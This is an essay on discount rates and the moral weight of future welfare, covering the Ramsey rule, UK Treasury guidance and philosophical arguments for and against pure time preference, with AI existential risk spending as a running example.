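# Discounting future welfare in decisions about AI and existential risk

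## What a discount rate is and what it does to the far future

Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it arrives. Governments discount when they decide whether a railway or a vaccination programme is worth its price, and economists do it when they work out how much to spend on limiting climate change. It has much larger effects when a decision could change how long humanity lasts. Suppose a government spends £1 billion this year on making artificial intelligence (AI) safer, and this slightly lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally lasting loss of humanity's prospects. People alive now pay the whole bill, and some of them benefit, since the catastrophe might have killed them. But if humanity would last for thousands of years without such a catastrophe, most of those who stand to gain will live centuries from now, so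 the value of the spending depends on how much their welfare counts today.

A discount factor is the weight a planner gives now to one unit of welfare at a later date. A factor of 1 means full weight, and 0.5 means half. If welfare loses weight at a steady yearly rate δ, the factor after t years is 1/(1 + δ)^t. Many economists discount continuously and use e^(−δt) instead, which differs little at low rates. Economists call δ the rate of pure time preference when welfare counts for less only because it comes later. Three rates give the following weights.

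| Yearly rate δ | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 500 years | Weight after 1,000 years | Half of all weight falls before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | year 693 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.007 | 5 in 100,000 | year 69 |
| 3% | 0.05 | 4 in 10 million | 1.5 in 10 trillion | year 23 |

At a discount rate of 3% a year, sparing one person a year of misery today outweighs sparing two million people a year of the same misery five centuries from now. Discounting compounds, so small differences between rates have large effects over long periods. A unit of welfare a thousand years from now counts about 2.5 trillion times as much at 0.1% as at 3%.

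The last column is calculated for an endless future in which the same number of people, equally well off, live in every year. With continuous discounting, the weights of all the years add up to 1/δ. The weights of the first T years add up to (1 − e^(−δT))/δ, which is half the total when T equals ln 2/δ, or roughly 0.693/δ. At 1%, the whole endless future counts for as much as a hundred years of present welfare at full weight, and at 3% for as much as 33 years. If the population grows, the halfway point comes later, because more people live in the years with smaller weights. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, points out that even a comparatively low rate gives almost no weight to far-off centuries and millennia if it compounds without limit. At 0.1%, for example, the weight after ten thousand years is about 5 in 100,000.

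### The Ramsey rule

Governments mostly discount money, or the consumption it buys, and the rate for money includes more than δ. In *Discounting for Public Policy*, a survey of the debate, Greaves (2017) considers a small investment in which someone gives up k units of consumption today so that someone else can have one more unit in t years. The largest k worth giving up is the discount factor for consumption.

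Two things push k below 1. The first is pure time preference, which multiplies the later benefit by e^(−δt). The other is that the later person may be richer, in which case an extra unit does her less good. How much less depends on the curvature η, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With η at 1, a pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich; with η at 2, a quarter as much. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, the extra unit in t years does e^(−ηgt) times the good it would do today. Multiplying the two gives k = e^(−(δ + ηg)t), so money should lose weight at the yearly rate

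r = δ + ηg.

This is the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who published the analysis behind it in 1928.

The independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) examines the rate in the Green Book, the UK government's manual for appraising its spending. It puts δ at 0.5%, η at 1.25 and growth at 1.5% a year. With these values, the rule gives 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% = 2.375%, before any adjustment for risk. Over a century, growth of 1.5% makes people about 4.4 times as rich, so an extra pound does 0.16 times as much good as it does now. Pure time preference multiplies that by 0.61, which leaves the pound with a little under a tenth of its present weight. Most of the fall comes from the expectation that people will be richer.

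People who accept the rule can still disagree widely about r because they disagree about the rule's inputs. Greaves traces the dispute between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over climate policy almost entirely to their discount rates, 1.4% for Stern and 5% for Nordhaus.

### Different reasons for counting later benefits less

The word "discounting" covers at least five reasons for giving a later benefit less weight, and a single percentage can hide which of them it reflects. The reason in the Ramsey rule is that later people are expected to be richer. This is a prediction, and if people in 2150 turn out poorer than people today, g is negative and an extra pound should count for more then than now. Freeman and Groom partly allow for this by taking half a percentage point off the rate because disasters might leave society poorer. They also recommend a starting rate of 1.5%,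 against 3% for ordinary projects, for spending whose benefits come mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparedness and protection against the largest terrorist attacks.

Capital also earns a return. At 3% a year, £1 grows to about £19 in a century, so a project that costs £1 now and yields £10 in a hundred years does worse than leaving the money invested. As Greaves explains, this comparison shows whether the project beats another investment. A project that fails this test can still be better than spending the money on ourselves. The return measures how cheaply we can provide goods to a later person, not how much her welfare matters. If the danger is extinction, there may be nobody left to use the invested money.

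Another reason to discount a future benefit is that it may never arrive. A war might destroy a railway, a new technology might make it useless, or humanity might be gone. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) adds 1% a year for catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom object that this allowance combines the end of society with individual deaths and obsolete projects, without specifying how much each contributes. Stern's much lower figure of 0.1% is an allowance for extinction, though the literature often presents it as his rate of pure time preference. Someone who discounts for this reason multiplies future welfare by the chance that it will occur, and can still hold that it counts in full if it does.

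Uncertainty about whether an action will help future people is separate from uncertainty about whether those people will exist. Humanity may well exist in 2500, but no one can say whether this year's AI safety research will have helped the people living then. This uncertainty does not grow by a fixed percentage each year, so a yearly rate is a clumsy way to allow for it. In the annexes to their review, Freeman and Groom argue that discounting only makes sense if analysts can list the possible outcomes and assign probabilities to them. They suggest that this may be impossible for catastrophic disruption from AI, for example, and call discounting "toothless" in such cases. They also warn that analysts too often claim this kind of uncertainty when the probabilities are merely hard to estimate. For effects more than 125 years away, they recommend that the Treasury stop using a standard rate and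 analyse the welfare effects directly.

Pure time preference means giving welfare less weight solely because it comes later. Suppose a future person is no richer than we are, the benefit is certain to reach her, no better investment is available, and we know exactly what our act will do. Discounting her welfare even then would be pure time preference. Objections to pure time preference need not apply to the other reasons for discounting, and evidence for those reasons does not support it.

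HM Treasury's guidance of February 2026 uses a standard discount rate of 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1.0% for catastrophic risk and 2.0% for rising wealth. For appraisals that run beyond fifty years, the Treasury also publishes a schedule of weights that leaves out pure time preference. On that schedule, a benefit 300 years away has a weight of only 0.0035, even though the yearly rate falls from 3% to 1.29% over the period. A planner with no pure time preference can therefore give almost no weight to the distant future, provided she is confident that people then will be rich or that a disaster will happen first.

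### Why a rate for money does not carry over to lives

An extra £100 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. That is much harder to believe of an extra year of healthy life or a year free of pain. HM Treasury accepts this in its February guidance, which drops the wealth term for effects on life and health and discounts them at 1.5% a year instead of 3.5%. On the Treasury's schedules, money sixty years from now has a weight of 0.15, and health has a weight of 0.44.

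Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate health rate, but they do not think the weight given to lives should fall as fast as the weight given to money. They would convert health into pounds year by year, using a price that rises as people get richer, and then discount those pounds like any others. They say that if the price rises by 2% a year, the result is almost the same as under the separate health rate. Over thirty years, the weight of £1 falls to 0.356 at the old 3.5% rate, while the price of health rises 1.81 times. The product is 0.645, compared with 0.640 on the health schedule. Both methods therefore depend on a judgement about what a life will be worth in pounds at the later date. Applying the money rate directly to lives assumes that this price never rises, even as people get richer, and few would defend that assumption if it were stated explicitly.

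The government has since lowered the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, as the University of York (2026) announced after the review. The government will publish its full response at the budget on October 28, according to a news story carried by Euronext.

A second obstacle arises when extinction is at stake. Greaves presents the Ramsey rule as a guide to marginal projects, which are too small to change the general course of the economy. A new bridge is marginal in this sense. A decision that might end humanity, or multiply economic growth, changes g itself, so there is no fixed growth rate to put into the formula. Tarsney makes a related complaint about climate policy, arguing that the assumptions behind the wealth term do not fit the most important long-term costs. For choices about AI, it seems safer to start with welfare and δ, and to bring in money only where people gain or lose money.

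### People who may never be born

The choice of δ affects how much later welfare counts, but it doesn't settle whether people who may never be born count at all. Greaves notes that the standard framework takes the size of the future population as given. Anyone who uses the same sum to compare a large future population with a smaller one, or with none, also assumes that total welfare is what matters and that additional good lives add to it. Comparing survival with extinction always means comparing future populations of different sizes.

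On an impersonal view, the welfare of people who may never be born also counts. Extinction is then bad for the people it kills, and worse because it prevents all later lives. On a person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. Someone who never exists loses nothing, so the absence of later lives doesn't make extinction worse.

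The person-affecting view can shorten the horizon (the span of future time whose effects influence a decision) as sharply as a high discount rate. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive, with forty years left on average, and that humanity goes extinct immediately. With δ at zero, the loss is 320 billion years of life on the person-affecting view, and 80 trillion on the impersonal view if humanity would otherwise have lasted ten thousand years at the same size. If δ is instead 2.5% on the impersonal view, the weights of an endless future add up to 1/0.025, or forty years, and the loss is again 320 billion. A planner who held the person-affecting view with no discounting would therefore spend as much to prevent extinction as one who held the impersonal view with a 2.5% rate, though for different reasons.

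The two planners disagree about other choices. Suppose buried waste will poison a town in 300 years, and the same people will live there whatever we do now. The planner with δ at 2.5% gives their suffering a weight of about 6 in 10,000, while the planner with the person-affecting view and δ at zero gives it full weight. In practice, though, any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after some generations there may be hardly anyone who would have existed whatever we chose. If the second planner applies her view strictly, she again counts only people alive now and their near successors.

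Four positions on how much weight to give the far future have serious defenders. Those who favour full weight accept temporal impartiality, the view that when welfare occurs has no moral importance in itself, and set δ at zero. Others hold that we may, or even should, care more about ourselves and the next few generations than about strangers a thousand years away. A third group would let people set the rate, through markets or as citizens, because it is their money and their government. A fourth group gives future welfare full weight in principle but uses a short horizon in practice, because they doubt that humanity will last long enough to benefit, or that anyone can foresee the effects of today's actions so far ahead.

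## The case for giving future welfare full weight

The view that δ should be zero is older than the formulas that contain δ. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick asked how much we should consider posterity when its interests conflict with those of people alive now. He answered that, from what he called a universal point of view, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". He would discount a distant benefit only for uncertainty, because we know less about how our acts will affect later people and cannot even be sure that there will be any.

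Economists took up the view in the early twentieth century. Pigou (1920), in *The Economics of Welfare*, called the government a trustee for unborn generations. He wanted it to protect them "in some degree" against "our irrational discounting", if necessary by passing laws to conserve natural resources that can run out. He blamed the preference for the present on our "telescopic faculty". Beard and Kaczmarek quote that phrase in their reply to this tradition, *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save, and assumed that later enjoyments count as much as earlier ones. He wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination", though he conceded that his rule calls for far more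 saving than anyone would normally suggest. The Oxford economist Roy Harrod held the same view in 1948.

Pigou and Ramsey mostly explain why people discount, rather than argue that discounting is wrong. If people discount because they can't picture the future vividly, their preference is poor evidence that later welfare matters less, but someone could still have a good reason for it. Ramsey himself had sounded less opposed to discounting some time before the paper, when he told a private Cambridge society in an after-dinner talk that the world will one day cool and everything will die, but that the present value of this "at compound discount is almost nothing". Beard and Kaczmarek suspect that the famous sentence in the paper merely repeats Pigou's orthodoxy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) prefers a suggestion by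 the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, that Ramsey gave his personal rate in the talk and the right rate for public decisions in the paper. On that reading he was consistent, and close to Sidgwick, in holding that a person may give more weight to what is near but a planner for the whole community may not.

The zero rate later became the usual view among philosophers. In *Discounting the Future*, Broome (1994) reported that most philosophers opposed pure time preference, and he thought that more economists rejected it than approved of it. He attributed much of the apparent disagreement between the two professions to a misunderstanding, because economists usually discount commodities while philosophers are thinking of well-being.

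Broome assumed the zero rate and expressly declined to argue for it. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that philosophers may agree on zero because they have neglected reasons that depend on who is acting and on that person's relationship to those affected. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence by itself, so the case for a zero rate depends on the arguments for it.

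### Distance in time and distance in space

One argument is that benefits alike in every morally relevant respect should count equally, and that the date of a benefit is not morally relevant, so a benefit should not count for less merely because it comes later. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, which means the argument depends on whether dates are morally relevant.

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argues against discounting future welfare by comparing time with space. Our families and most of our fellow citizens live closer to us than strangers do, so we tend to have weaker obligations to people who are farther away. Yet no one proposes that we care less about the effects of our acts by some percentage for each yard of distance, and Parfit sees no better case for doing so for each year.

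Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give an example that tests whether the date of a harm matters in itself. You must choose between preventing the torture of one person in ten years and of two people in a hundred years, and nothing else depends on your choice. They think you should clearly save the two. Most readers will agree, but the example only counts against discount rates above about 0.8%. At the UK Treasury's 0.5%, welfare in ten years counts 1.6 times as much as welfare in a hundred years, so someone who used that rate would also save the two. Testing lower rates requires harms that are closer in size. If each choice would save one person, and the later torture would last slightly longer, anyone who still chose to save the later victim would be rejecting even very low rates.

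Many people would object that we may favour those near us. Few think a parent does wrong if she saves her own child before several strangers. But she need not believe that her child's welfare is worth more than theirs. She favours the child because of their relationship, and would do so even if the child were on another continent. The comparison with space therefore still holds as a claim about distance. But it doesn't show that a government, acting for particular people, must weigh everyone equally, and Parfit accepts that we may give some priority to our children and fellow citizens. Special duties to nearer generations could justify favouring them in a way that looks like a positive δ, even if Sidgwick is right about value.

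Beard and Kaczmarek add that time differs from space in ways that affect us as agents. We can influence only what comes after us, and we can't travel to people in other times as we can to people in other places. These differences do not obviously favour one later date over another. We can't help the dead because causes precede their effects, but we can affect people in both 2100 and 2500, so ranking one group above the other requires some other reason.

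### How many later deaths one death outweighs

A yearly discount rate also determines how many later deaths one present death outweighs. At any constant positive rate, that number grows without limit as the later deaths move further into the future. If one death is never worse than a million deaths of the same kind, however much later those occur, then every constant positive rate is wrong. The figures below are for deaths that are equally certain and equally bad for those who die.

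| Constant yearly rate δ | Deaths in 500 years that one death today outweighs | Years until one death today outweighs a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 13,800 |
| 0.5% | 12 | 2,800 |
| 1% | 145 | 1,400 |
| 3% | 2.6 million | 470 |

The result looks no better when someone in the past discounts our lives. An official who used a 3% rate in 1526 would have judged one death in that year worse than 2.6 million deaths in 2026. Parfit gives a similar example with a 5% rate and deaths from escaped radiation in 400 years. He says that one death next year would count for more than a billion of them, but the correct number is roughly 300 million, which is still large enough for his argument.

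A defender of discounting could adopt a very low rate. The exchange rate of 12 to 1 at 0.5% is much less shocking than 2.6 million to 1, and someone who believes in special duties to her own generation might accept it. But a low constant rate only moves the shocking cases further into the future. At 0.1%, one death today outweighs a million deaths about fourteen thousand years from now. If people lack firm intuitions about so remote a date, I suspect it is mostly because they doubt that anyone will be alive then or that our acts will still matter, and the example assumes that both are true.

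### Rates that fall over time

The argument about deaths doesn't refute every form of pure time preference, because the yearly rate need not be constant. Suppose δ is 2% for the first fifty years after a decision and zero after that. The weight falls to 0.37 after fifty years and stays there, so one death today counts as much as about 2.7 deaths in either 500 years or a million years. Parfit suggests that any discount for kinship should level off in this way. Perhaps we should care more about our children than our grandchildren, but he sees no reason to care more about the fifteenth generation than the sixteenth.

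A falling discount rate permanently avoids the argument only if the weight on future welfare levels off above zero. Suppose the weight is 1/(1 + 0.03t), where t is the number of years from now. This drops quickly at first and then more slowly. One death today counts as much as 16 deaths 500 years from now, which some people could accept. But the weight keeps falling toward zero, so one death today counts as much as about 30,000 deaths a million years from now.

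When Ramsey included discounting in his calculations, he used a constant rate, which he called the only assumption compatible with successive generations having the same system of preferences. His illustrative rate was about three-quarters of one per cent a year, at which welfare counts for twice as much as welfare a century later. If people in 1928 instead applied a higher rate to the first fifty years ahead of them and a lower rate after that, they would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate. People in 2000 who followed the same rule would compare them at the higher rate, and so would give the enjoyments in 2050 less weight relative to those in 2000 than people in 1928 did.

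A discount rate that falls to zero after a fixed period can lead planners to reverse a decision. Suppose a planner in 2026 sets up a fund that can save either 100 lives in 2126 or 150 lives in 2176, and she discounts at 2% a year for the first fifty years and at zero after that. Both dates are more than fifty years away, so both groups have a weight of 0.37, and she reserves the money for the 150. In 2126 her successors apply the same schedule from their own date. The 100 lives now have full weight, while the 150 count as only 56. The successors spend the money on the 100, although they have learned nothing new and hold the same values she did.

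The conflict disappears only when the relative weight of welfare at two dates doesn't depend on when someone compares them. Write D(t) for the weight of welfare t years after the decision, with D(0) = 1. For someone deciding today, welfare at s + t years counts D(s + t)/D(s) times as much as welfare at s years. For someone deciding s years from now, the ratio is D(t). The two ratios agree for all s and t only if D(s + t) = D(s) × D(t). Among weights that change smoothly with time, only those with a constant yearly discount rate meet this condition, and that rate can be zero.

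Someone could keep a falling schedule by tying it to the calendar, so that all later generations used the weights we chose in 2026 and agreed with our plans. But we would then have favoured our own contemporaries while forbidding our successors to favour theirs, which is hard to defend unless 2026 is special. It seems more natural to accept the disagreement, since a mother and her daughter can each favour their own children without either being confused. In practice, though, a plan that benefits the distant future may not last unless its makers can bind their successors or persuade them to give up favouring their own contemporaries.

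Supporters of a zero rate can argue that it avoids a problem with each kind of discounting. A constant positive rate makes one death today outweigh millions of deaths far enough in the future, and a falling rate makes generations with the same values disagree about what to do. I find the first problem much more serious, because people who believe in special duties should expect generations to disagree anyway.

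### Replacing one rate with several reasons

Parfit's other argument is that the respectable reasons for discounting an effect concern how likely it is, how rich the people it reaches will be, or how much it would cost to compensate them, not its date. None of these changes by the same percentage every year, so combining them into one rate misstates the reasons for discounting and sometimes leads to the wrong choice. Parfit thinks we should count each reason separately, where it applies. He and the economist Tyler Cowen later developed the argument in *Against the Social Discount Rate*.

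Compensation payments show how a single discount rate can mislead. Suppose a policy may cause genetic deformities, and the government would pay each affected child a fixed sum. It can set aside less for a deformity in twenty years than for one next year, because the money can earn a return in the meantime. Now suppose the government will never pay, because no one will be able to tell which deformities the policy caused. The reason for discounting no longer applies, but an analyst who had built it into a discount rate might not notice. She would go on counting the later deformity for less, though no one would be compensated.

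Some economists want a discount rate because otherwise a small benefit that lasted forever could justify any sacrifice today. Parfit replies that people who fear this believe in a limit on what one generation must give up for others, and should say so. Suppose we could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later, with the same sacrifice. The limit would be irrelevant to this choice, but a discount rate could still lead us to prevent the minor one.

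The argument works by elimination, so it could fail if the list of reasons for discounting is incomplete. Parfit considers six and finds that none supports pure time preference. Another reason might, and Mogensen thinks philosophers have dismissed reasons of kinship too quickly. Parfit also sets aside the claim that a democratic government should discount because its voters do. He says that whether a government should override its citizens is a different question from whether the citizens are right.

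If humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, the chance that a future person will exist falls by the same percentage each year, just as it would under a yearly discount rate. In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, Mintz-Woo argues against Parfit and Broome that probability can justify a positive discount rate on future welfare. Beard and Kaczmarek similarly think it is partly a matter of terminology whether we include a background risk of extinction in the discount rate or account for it separately, provided the risk doesn't depend on the decision. Spending on AI safety doesn't meet that condition, because its purpose is to lower the risk. Even when the condition is met, the rate reflects the chance that future people won't exist, not a pure time preference.

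Separating the reasons also takes work. Broome describes an ideal method in which an authority works out everyone's well-being at every time under each option and adds it up. He grants that no authority could do this in practice, which is why economists use market prices as a shortcut. Parfit himself allows that a discount rate might serve as a crude rule of thumb. Such a rule may do little harm for a bridge that lasts fifty years, but over five centuries small errors in the rate compound, and the facts it stands for have more time to diverge from it.

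### From a zero rate to strong longtermism

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a chief consideration in important choices today. Greaves and colleagues defend a stronger claim, that the long-run effects of our acts often matter more than anything else about them. They think this remains true if the long run begins only a century from now. A zero discount rate alone doesn't establish this claim, which also depends on a large expected future, a way of adding up value across people, some ability to affect the outcome, and a rule that we should weigh outcomes by their probabilities.

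They begin with an estimate they consider cautious. It assumes a 0.1% chance that humanity will survive for the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century. Multiplying ten million centuries by ten billion people and by 0.1% gives an expected future population of 100 trillion. They apply this figure to a $20 billion asteroid defence that, on an estimate they take from Matheny, would cut the chance of extinction by asteroid this century from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplying that reduction by 100 trillion gives 50 million expected lives saved, at $400 each.

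Almost all of this comes from giving distant lives full weight. Ten billion people a century is 100 million births a year. With δ at 1%, even an endless future counts for only as much as a hundred years of births, or 10 billion lives. The asteroid defence then saves the equivalent of 5,000 lives, at $4 million each. The falling schedule described above has a much smaller effect. Its weight never drops below 0.37, so the cost per life rises only from $400 to about $1,100. Someone who adopts such a schedule to avoid absurd exchange rates therefore still faces nearly the same case for longtermism.

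In an example about AI, Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion of grants would lower the chance of a catastrophic AI outcome by 0.001 percentage points. They calculate that a £10,000 donation could then do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, compared with about four lives if the same money went to the best programmes that help people now. The donation's benefit to people not yet born is worth at most two lives if δ is 0.5%, and at most one if δ is 1%. It exceeds four lives only if δ is below about 0.25%, a threshold that would change in proportion to the supposed reduction in risk.

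Some critics expect extinction risk to stay high, so they reject the premise that the expected future is large. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would last another thousand years on average, and the expected number of future people would be 100 billion instead of 100 trillion. The larger figure requires at least some chance that the yearly risk will fall to a tiny fraction of that level and stay there for a very long time.

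Sidgwick openly accepted adding up welfare across everyone who might live. He held that population growth is good until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest, even if the average falls along the way, and he noted that many utilitarians had overlooked this. People who hold a person-affecting view reject this sum. They care about making people happy but see no value in creating more happy people, so for them the 100 trillion possible lives give no reason to prevent extinction. Greaves and colleagues reply that we can also affect how well later people live, for instance by making it more likely that powerful and long-lasting AI systems have good values. This reply works against critics who care about the quality of whatever lives there will be, but it fails against the strict person-affecting view, because a change that large would alter who is born.

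Other critics doubt that we can foresee our effects on the distant future at all. Greaves and colleagues admit that most long-run effects are hard to predict, and rest their case on what they call persistent states. They compare the world to a windy putting green, where a ball rolls back and forth on the grass but stays in the hole if it drops in. Extinction is like the hole, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. We can know that extinction now would make a difference in the year 3000 without predicting the details of that year. The analogy doesn't help us judge whether a given act makes extinction less likely, which is harder to know.

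These premises alone don't make longtermist action a duty. Greaves and colleagues add that we must do what has the best effects when those effects are much better than those of the alternatives and the extra personal sacrifice is small. They compare us to someone who can wade into a pond to save a drowning child. A critic who gives special duties more weight could accept the calculation and still deny that it determines what she must do.

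### Tiny probabilities of vast value

The premise about expected value also faces an objection. If we multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, a valuable enough outcome can outweigh anything else, however improbable it is. A one-in-a-trillion chance of bringing about a future with 10^30 happy people has an expected value of 10^18 lives, so by this reasoning it would be better to take that chance than to save all 8 billion people alive for certain. Extravagant claims about the future could then determine what we do. Philosophers call this implication fanaticism, and many consider it a reason to reject any theory that implies it.

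The AI example relies on smaller probabilities than it first appears to. The largest benefit occurs only if the grants prevent a catastrophe, which has a one-in-100,000 chance, and humanity then lasts a billion years, which has a one-in-1,000 chance. Spending £1 billion therefore gives a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome, and donating £10,000 gives a one-in-ten-trillion chance. Greaves and colleagues mention that a tiny chance of settling other solar systems would make the expected population much larger still, but including it would make the result depend even more on improbable events.

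One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But if a million donors can each lower a risk by one in a million, they can together remove it, yet each might ignore her own contribution as too small. The threshold's effect also depends on how finely someone divides up the possible outcomes, since she can split any likely event into many unlikely ones.

Defenders of expected value have a more general reply. A 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives seems better than saving 1,000 for certain. Lowering the chance by another 1%, in relative terms, to save ten times as many people also seems worthwhile, as does the next exchange on the same terms. After 2,000 exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion, though the number of lives at stake is unimaginably large. Anyone who thinks this final gamble is worse than the certain rescue must either refuse an exchange at some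 point or deny that a series of improvements leaves things better overall. I don't think this makes the final gamble acceptable, but rejecting fanaticism also means accepting one of these two unattractive options.

The objection weakens the case for preventing AI catastrophe less than it weakens the claim that such work is thousands of times better than helping people now. If we ignore everyone born more than a thousand years from now, and assume that humanity would otherwise survive that long, 100 billion future people remain. On the same assumption about the grants, £10,000 is then worth ten lives, compared with four from the best programmes today. The advantage falls from 2,500 times to 2.5 times, but it no longer depends on humanity surviving for a billion years.

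The objection is also compatible with a zero rate. Someone can give full weight to the welfare of a person in the year 3000 and still refuse to base decisions on a one-in-ten-trillion chance. A positive δ would shrink the largest payoffs because they come late, but the objection is that they are improbable. It would also give less weight to a death in 500 years that was certain to happen.

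## The case for giving nearer people more weight

People who defend pure time preference as a moral view can accept Sidgwick's claim about value. They argue that our generation has closer ties to some later people than to others, and that these ties give us reasons to favour those nearer to us.

The economist Kenneth Arrow came to this view by asking how much a nation should save. In *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1996), he calculated that with δ at zero it should save at least two-thirds of its income, which he called an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on people alive now. He relied on Ramsey's result that if capital always earns the same return and δ is zero, the best share of income to save is 1/η, whatever the return. Arrow thought that η was 1.5 or less.

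Parfit wanted people with this worry to argue openly for a limit on sacrifice, and Arrow did so in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995). He argued that each of us has an obligation to treat everyone alike, but also a claim to be more than a means to other people's welfare. He found support in the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that morality does not always require what would be best from an impartial standpoint. Arrow applies this to whole generations, so each may add up its own welfare and that of all later generations, giving the later ones less weight. If that weight is one half, people in 2100 and people in 2500 both count half as much as we do, whereas a yearly discount would give people in 2500 less weight than people in 2100.

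Arrow derives a yearly discount rate by supposing that every generation favours itself over later ones. Each generation decides only how much to consume and how much to pass on, and the next then makes its own choice. Arrow reports that, in standard models, they end up saving as if they all discounted at one constant rate. Suppose generations last thirty years, capital earns 3% a year, η is 2, and each generation gives all later ones half the weight it gives itself. Each then passes on about 57% of its wealth, compared with 64% if it weighted all generations equally. Generations that discounted welfare at a constant 0.8% a year would also pass on about 57%. Arrow's own tentative figure for this rate, δ, was about 1%.

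That 0.8% describes how much these generations save, not how much they care about later people. At 0.8%, welfare in 500 years has less than a fiftieth of the weight of present welfare, yet every generation in the example gives it half. The gap arises because each generation expects its successors to spend part of what it leaves them. Arrow expressly set aside irreversible investments. Extinction is irreversible, so a generation deciding whether to prevent it should use the weight it gives to later people.

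### Kinship

Arrow explains why we might favour ourselves over everyone later, but not why we might favour our grandchildren over people in 2500. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?*, Mogensen gives a reason for this, which he calls discounting for kinship. The next generation consists of our children or, for people without children, their nieces and nephews. Most of us think that parents may put their children first, and to some extent must. This seems to hold less strongly for grandchildren, and less strongly still for each further generation. The discount therefore depends on how distantly people are related to us, and time matters only as a proxy for that. Kinship here means whatever gives family members reason to favour one another, whether or not it is genetic.

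Mogensen also draws on the philosopher J. Paul Kelleher, who thinks philosophers have misread economists. The formula behind the Ramsey rule is a weighted sum of welfare at different dates. Philosophers usually take this sum to measure how good an outcome is from an impartial standpoint. But economists could use Ramsey's mathematics without accepting his utilitarianism, and the weights could instead express what a particular group has reason to care about. On Kelleher's reading, showing that dates make no difference to value does not show that δ should be zero.

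Mogensen considers one other tie, the solidarity among people who live through the same events, such as a recession or a war. He thinks it justifies some extra weight, but far too little to matter for policy.

Kinship is a strong reason to give some people more weight, but it applies to few people. A Norwegian choosing between helping poor families in Bangladesh now and protecting their descendants from floods is equally unrelated to both groups, so kinship gives her no reason to put the living first. People also have different relatives, so it is hard to see how kinship could support a single discount rate for a whole society.

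Mogensen answers with a rescue case. Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and the two women can save exactly two of them if they act together. It seems clear that they should save their own children. Yet neither woman has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, so the reason to save both children belongs to the women jointly. In the same way, humanity as a whole may have reason to favour the next generation, because all its members are children of people alive now. Mogensen thinks this collective perspective is the right one for problems that need international cooperation, and mentions risks from AI as an example. He leaves open whether a group with no shared way of making decisions can have such reasons.

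### Nearness in time itself

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues for the bolder view that nearness in time itself always strengthens the duty to save people, so that we must sometimes save the smaller number. He imagines someone locked in a bunker with two missiles, only one of which she can disable. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other a town of 6,000 in seventy years. Many people tell Lloyd that she should save the 5,000. If the discount rate δ is constant, that choice requires it to be above about 0.26% a year.

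Lloyd also cites a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, in which the median respondent thought that a programme would have to save 324 lives a hundred years from now to match one that saved 100 lives this year. This implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. In the same survey, 64% of respondents called a death next year and a death in a hundred years equally bad. Lloyd sees no contradiction, because two deaths can be equally bad even if we have a stronger duty to prevent one of them. He warns against drawing firm conclusions from a single study.

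Lloyd bases the stronger duty on the fact that we can influence only what comes after us. People close together in time can affect nearly the same stretch of the future, so they share nearly the same set of possible duties. He thinks this common burden creates a bond, as friendship does, but admits that he can't yet define how much two people's burdens overlap. The argument also doesn't cover beings without moral agency, so it gives no reason to put animals alive now ahead of later ones. Beard and Kaczmarek object that merely possible duties are a strange basis for a bond. If everyone alive today had owned slaves, they would owe reparations that no later generation shared, but nobody thinks this possibility gives them a reason to favour one another.

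Beard and Kaczmarek prefer to combine special duties and shared burdens with an appeal to equality. It seems unfair, they argue, to ask poorer people to make sacrifices for richer people in the future. Parfit objected that some future people will be poor. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that the rich of that time should help them, just as today's billionaires are better placed than wealthy Victorians were to help today's poor. The equality argument is a good reason to ask less of people today, but it depends on wealth, so it would not support pure time preference as defined earlier.

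Another argument is that later people's existence depends on what we do. In an example from the economist Partha Dasgupta, we can either save someone who will live fifty more happy years, or let her die and create a new person who will have fifty equally happy years. Many people would save the living person, as a person-affecting view implies. That preference seems plausible, but it is again a reason to favour existing people over possible ones, and would apply even if the new person were born tomorrow.

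Beard and Kaczmarek's most original argument is that help can only go forward in time. Suppose that miners are trapped in two shafts, A and B, and rescuers can pass through a tunnel from A to B but not back. You are in shaft A and can help one person. The miners in B may get help from rescuers in either shaft, while those in A depend on people already there. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that you should care more about the miners in A, so that everyone receives equal care overall. People alive now are like the miners in A, because no one in the future can help them. The conclusion is less convincing if we know that the rescuers in B will do nothing, a case they leave unresolved.

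### Concern that halves with each generation

These ties don't determine a yearly discount rate, so deriving one requires an assumption about how quickly our concern declines. If it halves with each thirty-year generation, the weight on welfare after t years is 2^(−t/30), which means δ is about 2.3% a year. With a constant population, the entire infinite future then counts the same as about 43 years of present welfare.

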